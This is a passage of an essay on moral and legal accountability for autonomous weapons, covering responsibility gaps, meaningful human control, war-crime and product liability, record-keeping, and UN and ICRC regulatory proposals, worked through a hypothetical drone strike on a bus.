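Another solution is for one officer to agree before launch to answer for whatever the drone does. That gives victims' relatives someone to question, and it gives the officer a strong reason to ask about the drone's weaknesses. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) raises the problem that the delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander deny knowing what the weapon would do. Agreeing in advance to answer for the drone helps with this too.

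However, agreeing to answer for a death isn't the same as being at fault for it. Sparrow objects that this solution risks punishing officers for things they couldn't control. A fairer version would oblige the officer to explain what happened and help the victims' families, and would reserve punishment for people who had done something wrong. The officer must also be free to refuse, because someone who signs for a drone under orders has hardly accepted responsibility for it.

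### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this rules out autonomous weapons. They compare a weapon to a bridge. If a bridge marked for five tonnes collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is at fault, and if it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

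They use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability a system ought to have. For weapons, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build systems that meet it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions of use. If everyone did this, a weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and no one would be to blame. Someone might still owe compensation, just as the maker of a useful drug may owe it to the few patients the drug harms.

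The arrangement has to be fair to the civilians who bear the risk. Simpson and Müller adapt an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Help most people, endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
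| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Endangering some people is objectionable even though it saves lives overall, because a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of others. Reducing everyone's risk by unequal amounts is easier to defend because everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could do this by removing the attacker's soldiers from danger and also making enemy civilians safer. They require the risk to civilians to be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technologically feasible.

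This is a good standard, but harder to meet than it looks. If human crews would make 1,000 attacks and get 3 per cent wrong, while drones would make 5,000 and get 1 per cent wrong, using drones would raise the number of wrong attacks from 30 to 50. The risk also has to fall for each group of civilians. Simpson and Müller suggest that weapons could pick out the pickup trucks on which Islamic State mounted heavy guns. If the drones spared townspeople but mistook irrigation pipes for guns, farmers could be in the same position as the million people in Lenman's example.

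A single death can't show whether a weapon meets the standard, just as one patient's side effects can't show whether a drug is acceptably safe. Judging that requires a reliable count of wrong attacks across many missions, which armies often lack. Until they have one, an army's claim that a death was a blameless accident deserves suspicion.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow himself later reached a provisional conclusion close to part of this reply. He found that the criticisms he had examined by then did not rule out ethical uses in some constrained roles against particular kinds of target, but he went on to look for a deeper objection.

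### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent the gap through design. They set two necessary conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
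- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

Tracking has to hold when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Shaya's radar network similarly relied partly on the ground around the vehicles.

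Giving a person a button to press isn't enough for meaningful control, since they may press it by reflex when a light comes on. Meaningful control also doesn't require someone to approve each attack at the last moment, if the weapon is limited to suitable operations and the people responsible for it understand it. An attack that meets both conditions may still be wrong. For example, a commander can meet them while knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the commander is then clearly to blame.

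Suppose a programmer sets the drone's limit at three expected civilian casualties, a commander chooses the town, and an operator has five seconds to intervene. The drone attacks at dusk, when its detector misses nearly everyone.

| Person | Does the drone respond to this person's reasons? | Does this person understand the drone and accept responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer, who wants to protect bystanders | No, because it counts only the people it detects | Knows about the detector, but thinks the commander alone is responsible |
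| Commander, who wants to protect the clinic | Yes, if the map and the drone's position are correct | Accepts responsibility, but doesn't know that the detector fails at dusk |
| Operator, who wants to stop if a taxi arrives | Only if the link works and the warning comes in time | Perhaps, but has almost no time to use that understanding |

The drone fails the tracking condition because it would attack whether the street was empty or full. The programmer has the knowledge and the commander accepts the responsibility, but neither does both, so the tracing condition also fails unless the operator meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this combination a responsibility gap. They recommend better training, which here would mean teaching the commander about the detector's weakness. If the commander still launched at dusk, there would be no gap, because the commander would have knowingly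 taken the risk.

The operator's responsibility depends mostly on what happened before the system was used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and designers should make this check possible. An operator who skipped the check may be at fault, unless the army gave them no chance to do it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want humans to remain the "accountability attractor". But an operator with only five seconds to act could easily be blamed without having had control, and automation bias makes it even harder to question the machine.

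If the programmer would accept three casualties and the commander only one, somebody has to decide whose reasons the drone should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition can't answer this moral question. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and even a drone that meets both of their conditions will make some mistakes.

### Defensible risks and culpable mistakes

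A death doesn't prove that someone made a bad decision, and a mission without casualties doesn't prove that everyone made good ones:

| What happened | Result | Who is at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flew in tested conditions with a justified limit, but a sound part broke unexpectedly | A passer-by died | Possibly nobody |
| A programmer typed a casualty limit of 30 instead of 3, and nobody checked it | The street was empty, so nobody was hurt | The programmer and whoever should have checked |
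| A commander ignored a warning not to fly at dusk | The drone found no target | The commander |
| A developer hid the detector's failure at dusk | A family died | The developer |

Investigators should therefore ask what each person knew, or should have found out, before the launch. They should also investigate mistakes that hurt nobody, because the same limit of 30 could kill people the next day. Records of who set each limit and why would help investigators avoid judging the decision by its result.

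A risk that was defensible at first can become indefensible after the drone makes a mistake. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that unpredictable AI gives users more opportunities to remain ignorant of the dangers, even after a weapon has harmed civilians. If a drone wrongly attacks a bus in the rain and later a lorry in sunshine, the commander may be right that the first attack revealed nothing about the risk to lorries, but this is a poor excuse if the commander never asked anyone to find out why the drone hit the bus.

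Refusing to use a drone can also be a culpable mistake. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the people who decide on force keep the moral burden, but that rejecting AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also leave them with "dirty hands". If a drone attack is expected to kill two civilians and an artillery attack six, a commander who chooses artillery only to avoid controversy shares responsibility for four extra expected deaths. But if the drone estimate came from ten trials and the true number could be as high as eight, artillery might be the defensible choice.

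## Legal liability of commanders, states, programmers and makers

Someone can be morally at fault for a death without having committed a crime, and a state or company can owe compensation for a death that was nobody's fault. A case can therefore fail against one party and succeed against another.

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to hunt for troop carriers on a supply road at dusk and sets the threshold for attack at 90 per cent. The classifier gives a long green vehicle a 93 per cent probability of being a troop carrier. An operator has five seconds to veto the attack, sees only a blurred close-up and lets it go ahead. The vehicle is a bus, and 20 civilians die. The manufacturer had told the army's purchasing office that the classifier mistakes one bus in 20 for a troop carrier at dusk, but nobody told the commander.

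No court is publicly known to have ruled on an autonomous strike. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. There seems to have been no such case since. Lawyers therefore have to predict how a court would rule from treaties and from cases about other machines.

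### Intent, knowledge and honest error

Two kinds of war crime in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, might apply. One is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects (Article 8(2)(b)(i) and (ii)). The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage (Article 8(2)(b)(iv)). The word "clearly" sets a higher bar than the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I, so an attack can be unlawful without being a crime.

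Neither fits the bus strike well. The commander and the operator meant to destroy a troop carrier and did not expect civilians to be inside. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as the passengers' deaths, a person must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier does not meet either condition.

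Article 30 probably also excludes recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk. Suppose the commander had received the warning and launched anyway. If one bus was expected on the road, the commander knew of a 5 per cent risk of a wrong attack, which is far from knowing that civilians would die. If 100 were expected, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be over 99 per cent, assuming the errors were independent and the drone attacked every vehicle it flagged. A prosecutor could argue that the commander then knew civilians would die, though not which ones. But Bo reads the Court's case law as requiring direct intent for crimes of this kind, and judges might also consider each flight separately.

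Other courts may be less strict. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, notes in *War Torts* that where no treaty fixes the mental element, international courts have convicted people who acted intentionally or recklessly. Such a court could convict a commander who ignored the warning, though it would be harder to convict one who never saw it. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, even *dolus eventualis*, the knowing acceptance of a risk, could be missing in most cases where people and machines choose targets together, because autonomy changes what those people can perceive and foresee.

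Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines crimes of attack by conduct rather than result. Twenty deaths therefore don't prove that a commander committed a crime, and a commander who deliberately sent a drone against a bus could be guilty even if the drone missed.

A commander who wanted to kill civilians might be harder to convict if he used unpredictable software. *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) examines people who deliberately use learning systems to commit crimes. If a commander picked a badly trained drone in the hope that it would attack buses, the intent would be clear. But a prosecutor may also have to prove the commander knew that the deaths would follow, which is difficult when even the programmers can't predict what the system will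 do.

The Statute covers fewer crimes in civil wars. It criminalizes attacks on civilians in those conflicts, but not launching a clearly excessive attack. The Court also needs either the state where the attack happened or the accused person's own state to accept its jurisdiction, unless the UN Security Council refers the case.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that none of this is a special objection to autonomous weapons. A soldier who destroys a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank isn't a war criminal, so Heller would worry only if machines widened the existing gap. Bo replies that lawyers shouldn't accept that gap as inevitable, and that nobody can tell whether machines would widen it without statistics on human errors. Heller is right that a tired pilot who made the same mistake would have the same defence. But the classifier's mistake will recur, because every drone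 that uses it will keep confusing buses with troop carriers at dusk until someone corrects it.

### The operator's failure to stop the attack

The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) describes Bo's analysis of a case in which a weapon set to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians. The operator did not choose the bus, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the operator's failure to veto the attack. Many national legal systems allow a person to be convicted of a crime by omission if they had a legal duty to prevent the harm and were able to do so. Bo asks when the same reasoning could apply to war crimes.

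An operator who recognised the bus and did nothing might be guilty. If the link had failed, the operator would have been unable to act. In the case described, the operator could have acted, at least in theory, but didn't know that the vehicle was a bus.

Bo expects prosecutions to move towards omissions like this, because people will increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out. This risks blaming whoever was closest. She notes that pilots were still blamed for some aviation accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. She also cites the "forced error", a human mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable. A mistake by a supervisor who has five seconds to judge a blurred picture comes close to that. She has therefore called for a treaty duty to keep weapons under human control, so that someone can stop an unlawful attack.

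### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks more promising because its standard of knowledge is lower. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A commander who never asked how the drone performed at dusk might meet the "should have known" standard.

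Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons strain every element of this doctrine, partly because commanders often lack technical expertise. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) finds two deeper problems.

Command responsibility assumes a relationship between people. To decide whether a commander has effective control, the International Criminal Court considers whether the commander can issue orders and make sure they are obeyed, promote or discipline members of the force, and start investigations. It also considers whether the commander represents the ideology that the subordinates follow. Some scholars reply that a commander can control a drone too, by withdrawing it, replacing it or limiting it to a certain area. Spadaro answers that this is true of every weapon, including missiles, which are not considered subordinates.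 Training soldiers in the law relies on their common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them, but neither applies to a drone.

The second problem is that a subordinate must first have committed a crime, including its mental element. A drone has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it can't commit one. Treating the human operator as the subordinate doesn't solve this, because an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't committed a crime either. The "should have known" standard for commanders therefore doesn't apply in either case.

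The doctrine still applies to what people do with drones. If an operator had deliberately destroyed buses before, and the commander knew but did nothing, Article 28 would fit the operator's next attack well.

### State responsibility

The state that launched the drone can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that breaks the rules to pay compensation where appropriate. The passengers' relatives would have to show a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, but not what the commander was thinking. The warning that the purchasing office never passed on would be strong evidence, because that office is part of the state.

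Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who questioned whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as an act of the person who used the software. For the state, the simplest answer is that it acted through the officer who launched the drone, as it would have if the officer had launched a missile that went off course. The case would be harder if the tests were sound, the warnings arrived and the army made every feasible check. The state would then probably have broken no rule, and the relatives would have no right to compensation.

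Enforcing a valid claim is difficult. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it decided that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The attacking state may also block claims in its own courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the US government, excludes claims arising from combat activities in wartime.

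Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, worries that uncertainty about who is accountable could deprive victims of a remedy. He also points out that these weapons leave a digital trail that could help bring criminals to justice. These records would be an advantage over a pilot's memory, but the army responsible for an attack usually controls them.

### Programmers and manufacturers

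A programmer may have written the classifier years before the strike, in another country and in peacetime, whereas war crimes require an armed conflict. The programmer also did not intend to harm bus passengers. Bo notes that the delay between the programming and the attack complicates causation, because others made decisions in between. Liability then depends on what the developer could foresee, and if the model is opaque, it may be impossible to trace the cause. A programmer who deliberately trained the drone to attack buses would be in a much worse legal position, but prosecutors will rarely find such a case.

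Unpredictability can protect a commander from a criminal conviction but count against a manufacturer in a negligence claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites decisions under which a defendant can be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if exactly how it happened was not. A maker that knows its classifier confuses vehicles can foresee an attack on the wrong one, so it can't escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted an attack on a particular bus.

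In the United States, a weapons maker may have another defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued because he had drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court protected contractors from such claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

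The Court limited this protection on 22 April 2026. A soldier, Winston Hencely, had sued the contractor Fluor after one of its employees carried out a suicide bombing on an American base in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that wartime combat doesn't protect a contractor that fails to carry out the government's instructions. Under the ruling, as summarized in the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), federal interests take precedence only where the conduct was in effect the military's own. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent.

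The two decisions suggest how this defence might work for the drone's manufacturer:

| What the manufacturer did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Built the classifier to the army's precise specification and warned about dusk | The defence probably succeeds |
| Skipped dusk tests that the contract required | The defence probably fails |
| Hid the results of the dusk tests | The defence probably fails |
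| Chose the training pictures itself because the contract left this open | Unclear |

In the case described, the manufacturer gave a warning, so it may well escape liability if the army specified the classifier closely enough. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to get the army's written approval for important settings, which would at least show who made each decision. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their approach to risk and their prices after the ruling. Congress could still widen this protection again or remove it.

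Even if the defence failed, the relatives would face other obstacles. They would have to persuade an American court to hear a claim about deaths in a foreign war, whereas Hencely was an American suing over an attack on an American base. They would also need evidence, and the three dissenting judges in *Hencely* feared that such lawsuits would expose sensitive documents and testimony about combat. The government can ask a court to exclude state secrets, which may end a claim, and the manufacturer may call its test data a trade secret.

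### Civilian crashes and defective products

Civilian law applies to more of these parties, though not always evenly. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for periods when Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted by her phone. The investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

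In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

The outcome fits Bo's concern about blaming the nearest human, although Vasquez had a much better chance to act than the drone's operator, because her job was to watch the road. The law was still more demanding than it would be for the bus, because prosecutors could charge carelessness as a crime and the family could threaten the company with a lawsuit it had good reason to settle.

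The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that their updates introduce. Blycha and colleagues note that judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

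A gardener injured by a delivery drone with faulty software could use these rules. The bus passengers' relatives probably couldn't, even if a European company built the drone, because courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened. Judges would also have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a weapon to be. They could reasonably decide that a weapon may endanger troop carriers but shouldn't mistake buses for them.

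### Records that show who decided what

All these claims depend on evidence about what the drone's sensors recorded and what each person knew. An army can design the drone and its procedures to preserve that evidence:

| What to record | What it would settle in the bus case |
|---|---|
| Images, other sensor data and the time | Could anyone have recognised a bus? |
| Confidence score and exact software version | Can an investigator reproduce the 93 per cent? |
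| Threshold, who set it and why | Who accepted the risk of error? |
| Warnings, with the name of each recipient | Who knew about the problem at dusk? |
| What the operator saw, and for how long | Was the veto usable? |

Kwik and Van Engers mention that designers may add randomness so that an enemy can't learn to manipulate a weapon. The record would then have to include the random values, because a replay without them might produce a different decision. The drone should also record why it approached from a particular direction, because its movement software can affect targeting.

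Because the drone's recordings may not survive the attack, the army should store the settings, approvals and warnings on the ground before launch. It can also give an outside body a digital fingerprint of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. That body could later detect tampering without having read any secrets in advance.

Each important setting should have a named person responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would link every autonomous system to at least one identifiable legal person. The registry would help most with a system that several companies built and updated.

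Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, also helped design a program that asks people to accept responsibility before a mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call it a responsibility advisor. Their prototype works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, and a server checks them.
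2. The operator picks a mission that a superior has already authorised.
3. The program explains every obligation to use force, one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts each one.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

If the governor blocks an attack during the mission, the program shows which rules the attack might break. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, are needed to override the block, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack at once. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the power to override a block altogether.

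Their logic for overrides contains a possible trap:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| May fire | No | Can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

The override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the operator recognises the bus and presses the override to stop the attack just as the governor withdraws its own permission, the drone can fire, according to the table. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent this if the software applied that check at the same moment, but a separate stop command that always means "do not fire" would be safer. Communications of the ACM later reported that Arkin compared the power to stop an attack to a big red button, which suggests a separate control.

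The advisor would have done little to protect the bus passengers, because it asks the operator to accept rules, such as an obligation to attack troop carriers, and the error was in the classifier. A better version would also show the classifier's error rate in the expected light and traffic, and require the commander to accept it. People may still click through the screens without reading them, but a commander who had signed off on an error rate of one bus in 20 at dusk would find it harder to claim ignorance.

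The prototype was only partly complete. In the one reported test, an experimenter posed as a new user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. One scenario was based on a helicopter attack in which the pilot received an order to kill a wounded man. The test did not show that the advisor improves decisions. Communications of the ACM found no sign that the Pentagon planned to use it.

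### Proposals for reform

The main proposals differ in who would have to answer for the bus strike and what the relatives would have to prove:

| Reform | Effect in the bus case |
|---|---|
| Strict liability of states for autonomous weapons | The state owes damages because its drone killed civilians, even if everyone was careful |
| A general duty to compensate civilians | Relatives receive a payment without proving a breach, whatever weapon caused the deaths |
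| A crime of reckless deployment | The commander is guilty only if they knew of the danger at dusk and had no good reason to launch |
| A treaty duty of human control | The state breaks the law by giving the operator an unusable veto |

Strict liability has a precedent in space law. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. States may resist a similar rule for weapons, because they expect weapons to cause damage far more often than satellites. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of autonomous systems if the people responsible have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. Some discouragement seems desirable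 for a weapon that kills bus passengers.

A general duty to compensate would treat victims more equally. It makes no difference to the relatives whether a drone or a pilot destroyed the bus, and a rule for autonomous weapons alone might encourage an army to use a less accurate pilot. The size of the payment affects whether the army has a financial reason to prevent errors. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 attacks and ten of them hit buses, killing 200 people. At $100,000 per death, the army would owe $20 million, or $20,000 per attack. An extra check that costs $5,000 per attack and halves the errors would save $10,000 per attack in compensation, more than it costs. At $5,000 per death, the army would owe $1,000 per attack, and the same check would save only $500 of that.

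The best argument for also making reckless deployment a crime is that payments alone would let a rich army treat civilian deaths as a running cost. The law would have to cover pilots and artillery crews too, or commanders could avoid it by choosing an older weapon. Commanders might hold back from justified attacks for fear of prison, but limiting the crime to conscious and clearly unjustified risks would address much of this concern. Good records would also protect commanders who had asked the right questions.

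Under that limit, a commander could avoid liability by not reading the test results, so the rules should require commanders to confirm before launch that they have seen the drone's error rates. In the bus case, the commander would still not be guilty of recklessness, because the warning never reached them. The person in the purchasing office who received it knew more about the danger than anyone who took part in the attack, so a useful law would also cover people who knowingly withhold a safety warning.

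## Whether to delegate the decision, and the rules so far

Even if someone can be held responsible for a wrongful attack, people disagree about whether an army should let software decide to attack. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Some opponents think a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if the supporters are right that fewer civilians would die. Governments have argued about rules for more than a decade, and by the end of 2026 they had not agreed whether to make any binding.

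### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. He argues that soldiers commit some of their worst acts out of fear, anger or revenge, which robots don't feel. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a man is armed when a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary. He expects machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly.

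Some disasters fit his argument. According to the US Navy's investigation, the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, misread correct data from their combat system and mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter. But the school at Minab was apparently hit because of an old record, and a machine using the same record would have made the same mistake. Suppose human crews make 40 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, 10 from fear or anger and 30 from mistaken identity. Machines that made none from fear or anger but 45 from mistaken identity would leave civilians worse off.

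The pilot of an armed drone sits far from the fighting and doesn't need to shoot in self-defence. The argument from self-preservation is therefore a reason to prefer drones to infantry, but it gives little reason to prefer autonomous drones to piloted ones.

A fair test would randomly assign similar missions to piloted and autonomous drones that carry the same weapons and use the same intelligence. Independent investigators would visit the sites and count wrongful attacks, civilian deaths and destroyed targets. If crews get 3 per cent of attacks wrong and autonomous drones 1 per cent, the test would need about 770 attacks by each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If autonomous drones get 2 per cent wrong, it would need about 3,800 by each.

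No army is publicly known to have run such a test, and running one in a war would be hard to justify. A safer version would show crews and software the same recorded scenes, using only scenes where investigators had already established who was there. But people watching recordings wouldn't feel the fear and anger that Arkin wants to remove, so this test would probably make the crews look better than they are in combat.

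Arkin's claim is plausible for some missions, but existing studies have not tested it. The simulations gave the ethical governor correct facts, and the aircraft-identification experiments studied people who received advice from an AI. Arkin's opponents also have no comparison showing that machines do worse.

His argument also supports keeping a person in the loop. If a crew would wrongly approve attacks on 10 per cent of the civilian vehicles it examines and the software 5 per cent, requiring both to approve would reduce the rate to 0.5 per cent, provided their errors were independent. This would miss some genuine targets and require a working communications link. Still, good software is a reason to let a machine veto a person's attack, while letting it attack alone requires further evidence.

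Autonomous weapons would lack mercy as well as fear and anger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that wanted a massacre could change the weapons' target list without having to persuade a crew.

### The dignity objection

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report. He argued that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and cannot die themselves. On this view, an autonomous weapon wrongs even an enemy soldier whom the army could lawfully kill, because it treats him as a pattern in sensor data.

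In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for the basis of this idea, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. On this view, an attack should be something one person does to another for a reason. Sparrow accepts that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, so the objection could weaken if people became used to these weapons.

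The usual reply is that artillery and mines don't deliberate either. A shell kills whoever is where it lands, and the gunners may never see them. If killing people this way is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why killing them with a drone that first checks for children would not be.

But someone decided to shell that place at that time and could be asked why. When a drone spends a day looking for trucks, nobody decides which particular truck it hits. A mine is a closer comparison, because nobody chooses its victim either. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they go on maiming civilians for years after a war. That is an objection to their effects, which a more accurate weapon might avoid. Anti-vehicle mines are still legal.

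The dignity objection is hardest to defend when accuracy saves many lives. Suppose piloted drones are expected to kill 20 people in a village and autonomous drones 10. Someone who thinks dignity always comes first would have to choose the piloted drones, though the villagers could reasonably prefer the autonomous ones. A defender could reply that some acts are wrong even when they save lives. For example, most people think a state may not torture one prisoner to prevent two murders. But torture is wrong whoever does it, whereas the army could lawfully use a shell to kill the same soldier that an autonomous drone would.

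Dignity therefore seems too weak a reason to reject a large, proven reduction in deaths. It is a stronger reason now, because nobody has yet proved a reduction.

Meeting this objection also requires more than a person pressing a button. If officers spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, as one of them alleged, their approval showed little respect for the people on the list. A programmer who takes the objection seriously would design the system to show the operator each target and its surroundings, and to make the operator record a reason for attacking it.

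In diplomacy, dignity is usually one argument among several. In a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026) before the November talks, three campaign groups focused on unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability, and mentioned dignity only at the end.

### Autonomous attacks on some targets only

A middle position is to allow machines to attack some targets in some settings. A ship's defensive gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and usually nobody is close enough to the missile to be hurt. A drone hunting fighters in a town has to judge people's conduct with civilians nearby.

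The ICRC's proposals follow this approach. The organization wants a binding agreement that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) recommended that the remaining weapons target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Since 2021 it has also called for human supervision and limits on where and for how long armies use these weapons.

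A programmer could turn these proposals into the following requirements:

| Proposed rule | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | No learning after launch; no attack outside tested conditions |
| No weapons that target people | No "soldier" class on the target list; detecting a person can only stop an attack |
| Only objects that are military by nature | List tanks and radars; leave out bridges and civilian trucks |
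| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | A timer, a map boundary and a counter that the drone cannot reset |
| Human supervision | A usable stop command; no new attack when the link fails |

The stability of a target's legal status explains the line between targeting people and targeting objects better than dignity does. A tank's status is more stable than a soldier's, so a drone is less likely to get it wrong. Dignity doesn't fully explain the line, because a tank's crew die when the drone hits it. The crew can also surrender, so the drone should still break off the attack if they climb out.

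The truck near the clinic is a borderline case because the rule would allow an attack on an army truck but not on a civilian truck carrying shells. A drone that can't reliably tell the two apart would have to leave both alone.

Nobody can program a ban on "unpredictable" weapons until the term is defined. Nobody can predict every response of a neural network, so a literal reading would ban nearly all of them. A workable definition would set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks, require enough independent trials to show that the drone stays within it, and block the drone wherever those trials don't apply.

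These limits have military disadvantages. Ukraine says its autonomous quadcopters have killed Russian soldiers, which the ICRC's rule would forbid. An army short of troops might want such weapons to stop infantry when jamming prevents its drone pilots from attacking. An enemy could also send more soldiers forward on foot, knowing that autonomous drones would ignore them. Piloted drones and other weapons could still attack those soldiers, so the rule would make defence harder but not impossible.

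The ban would be easy to evade in software. A drone needs to detect people to protect them, and an update could turn the same detector into a targeting system. The ICRC's wording would forbid this because it covers weapons "designed or used" against people, but an inspector looking at the drone from outside would see no change.

### What the UN expert group adopted

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, but these create no new legal duties.

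The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For a programmer, they would mean roughly this:

| Element | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law | People set the targets, area and time, and can intervene where the law requires it |
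| People can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects | The display gives error rates for the expected light, terrain and traffic |
| Prohibitions and restrictions based on humanitarian law | The drone can't start a mission if its effects would be indiscriminate |
| Measures on responsibility and accountability | The system records who set each limit |

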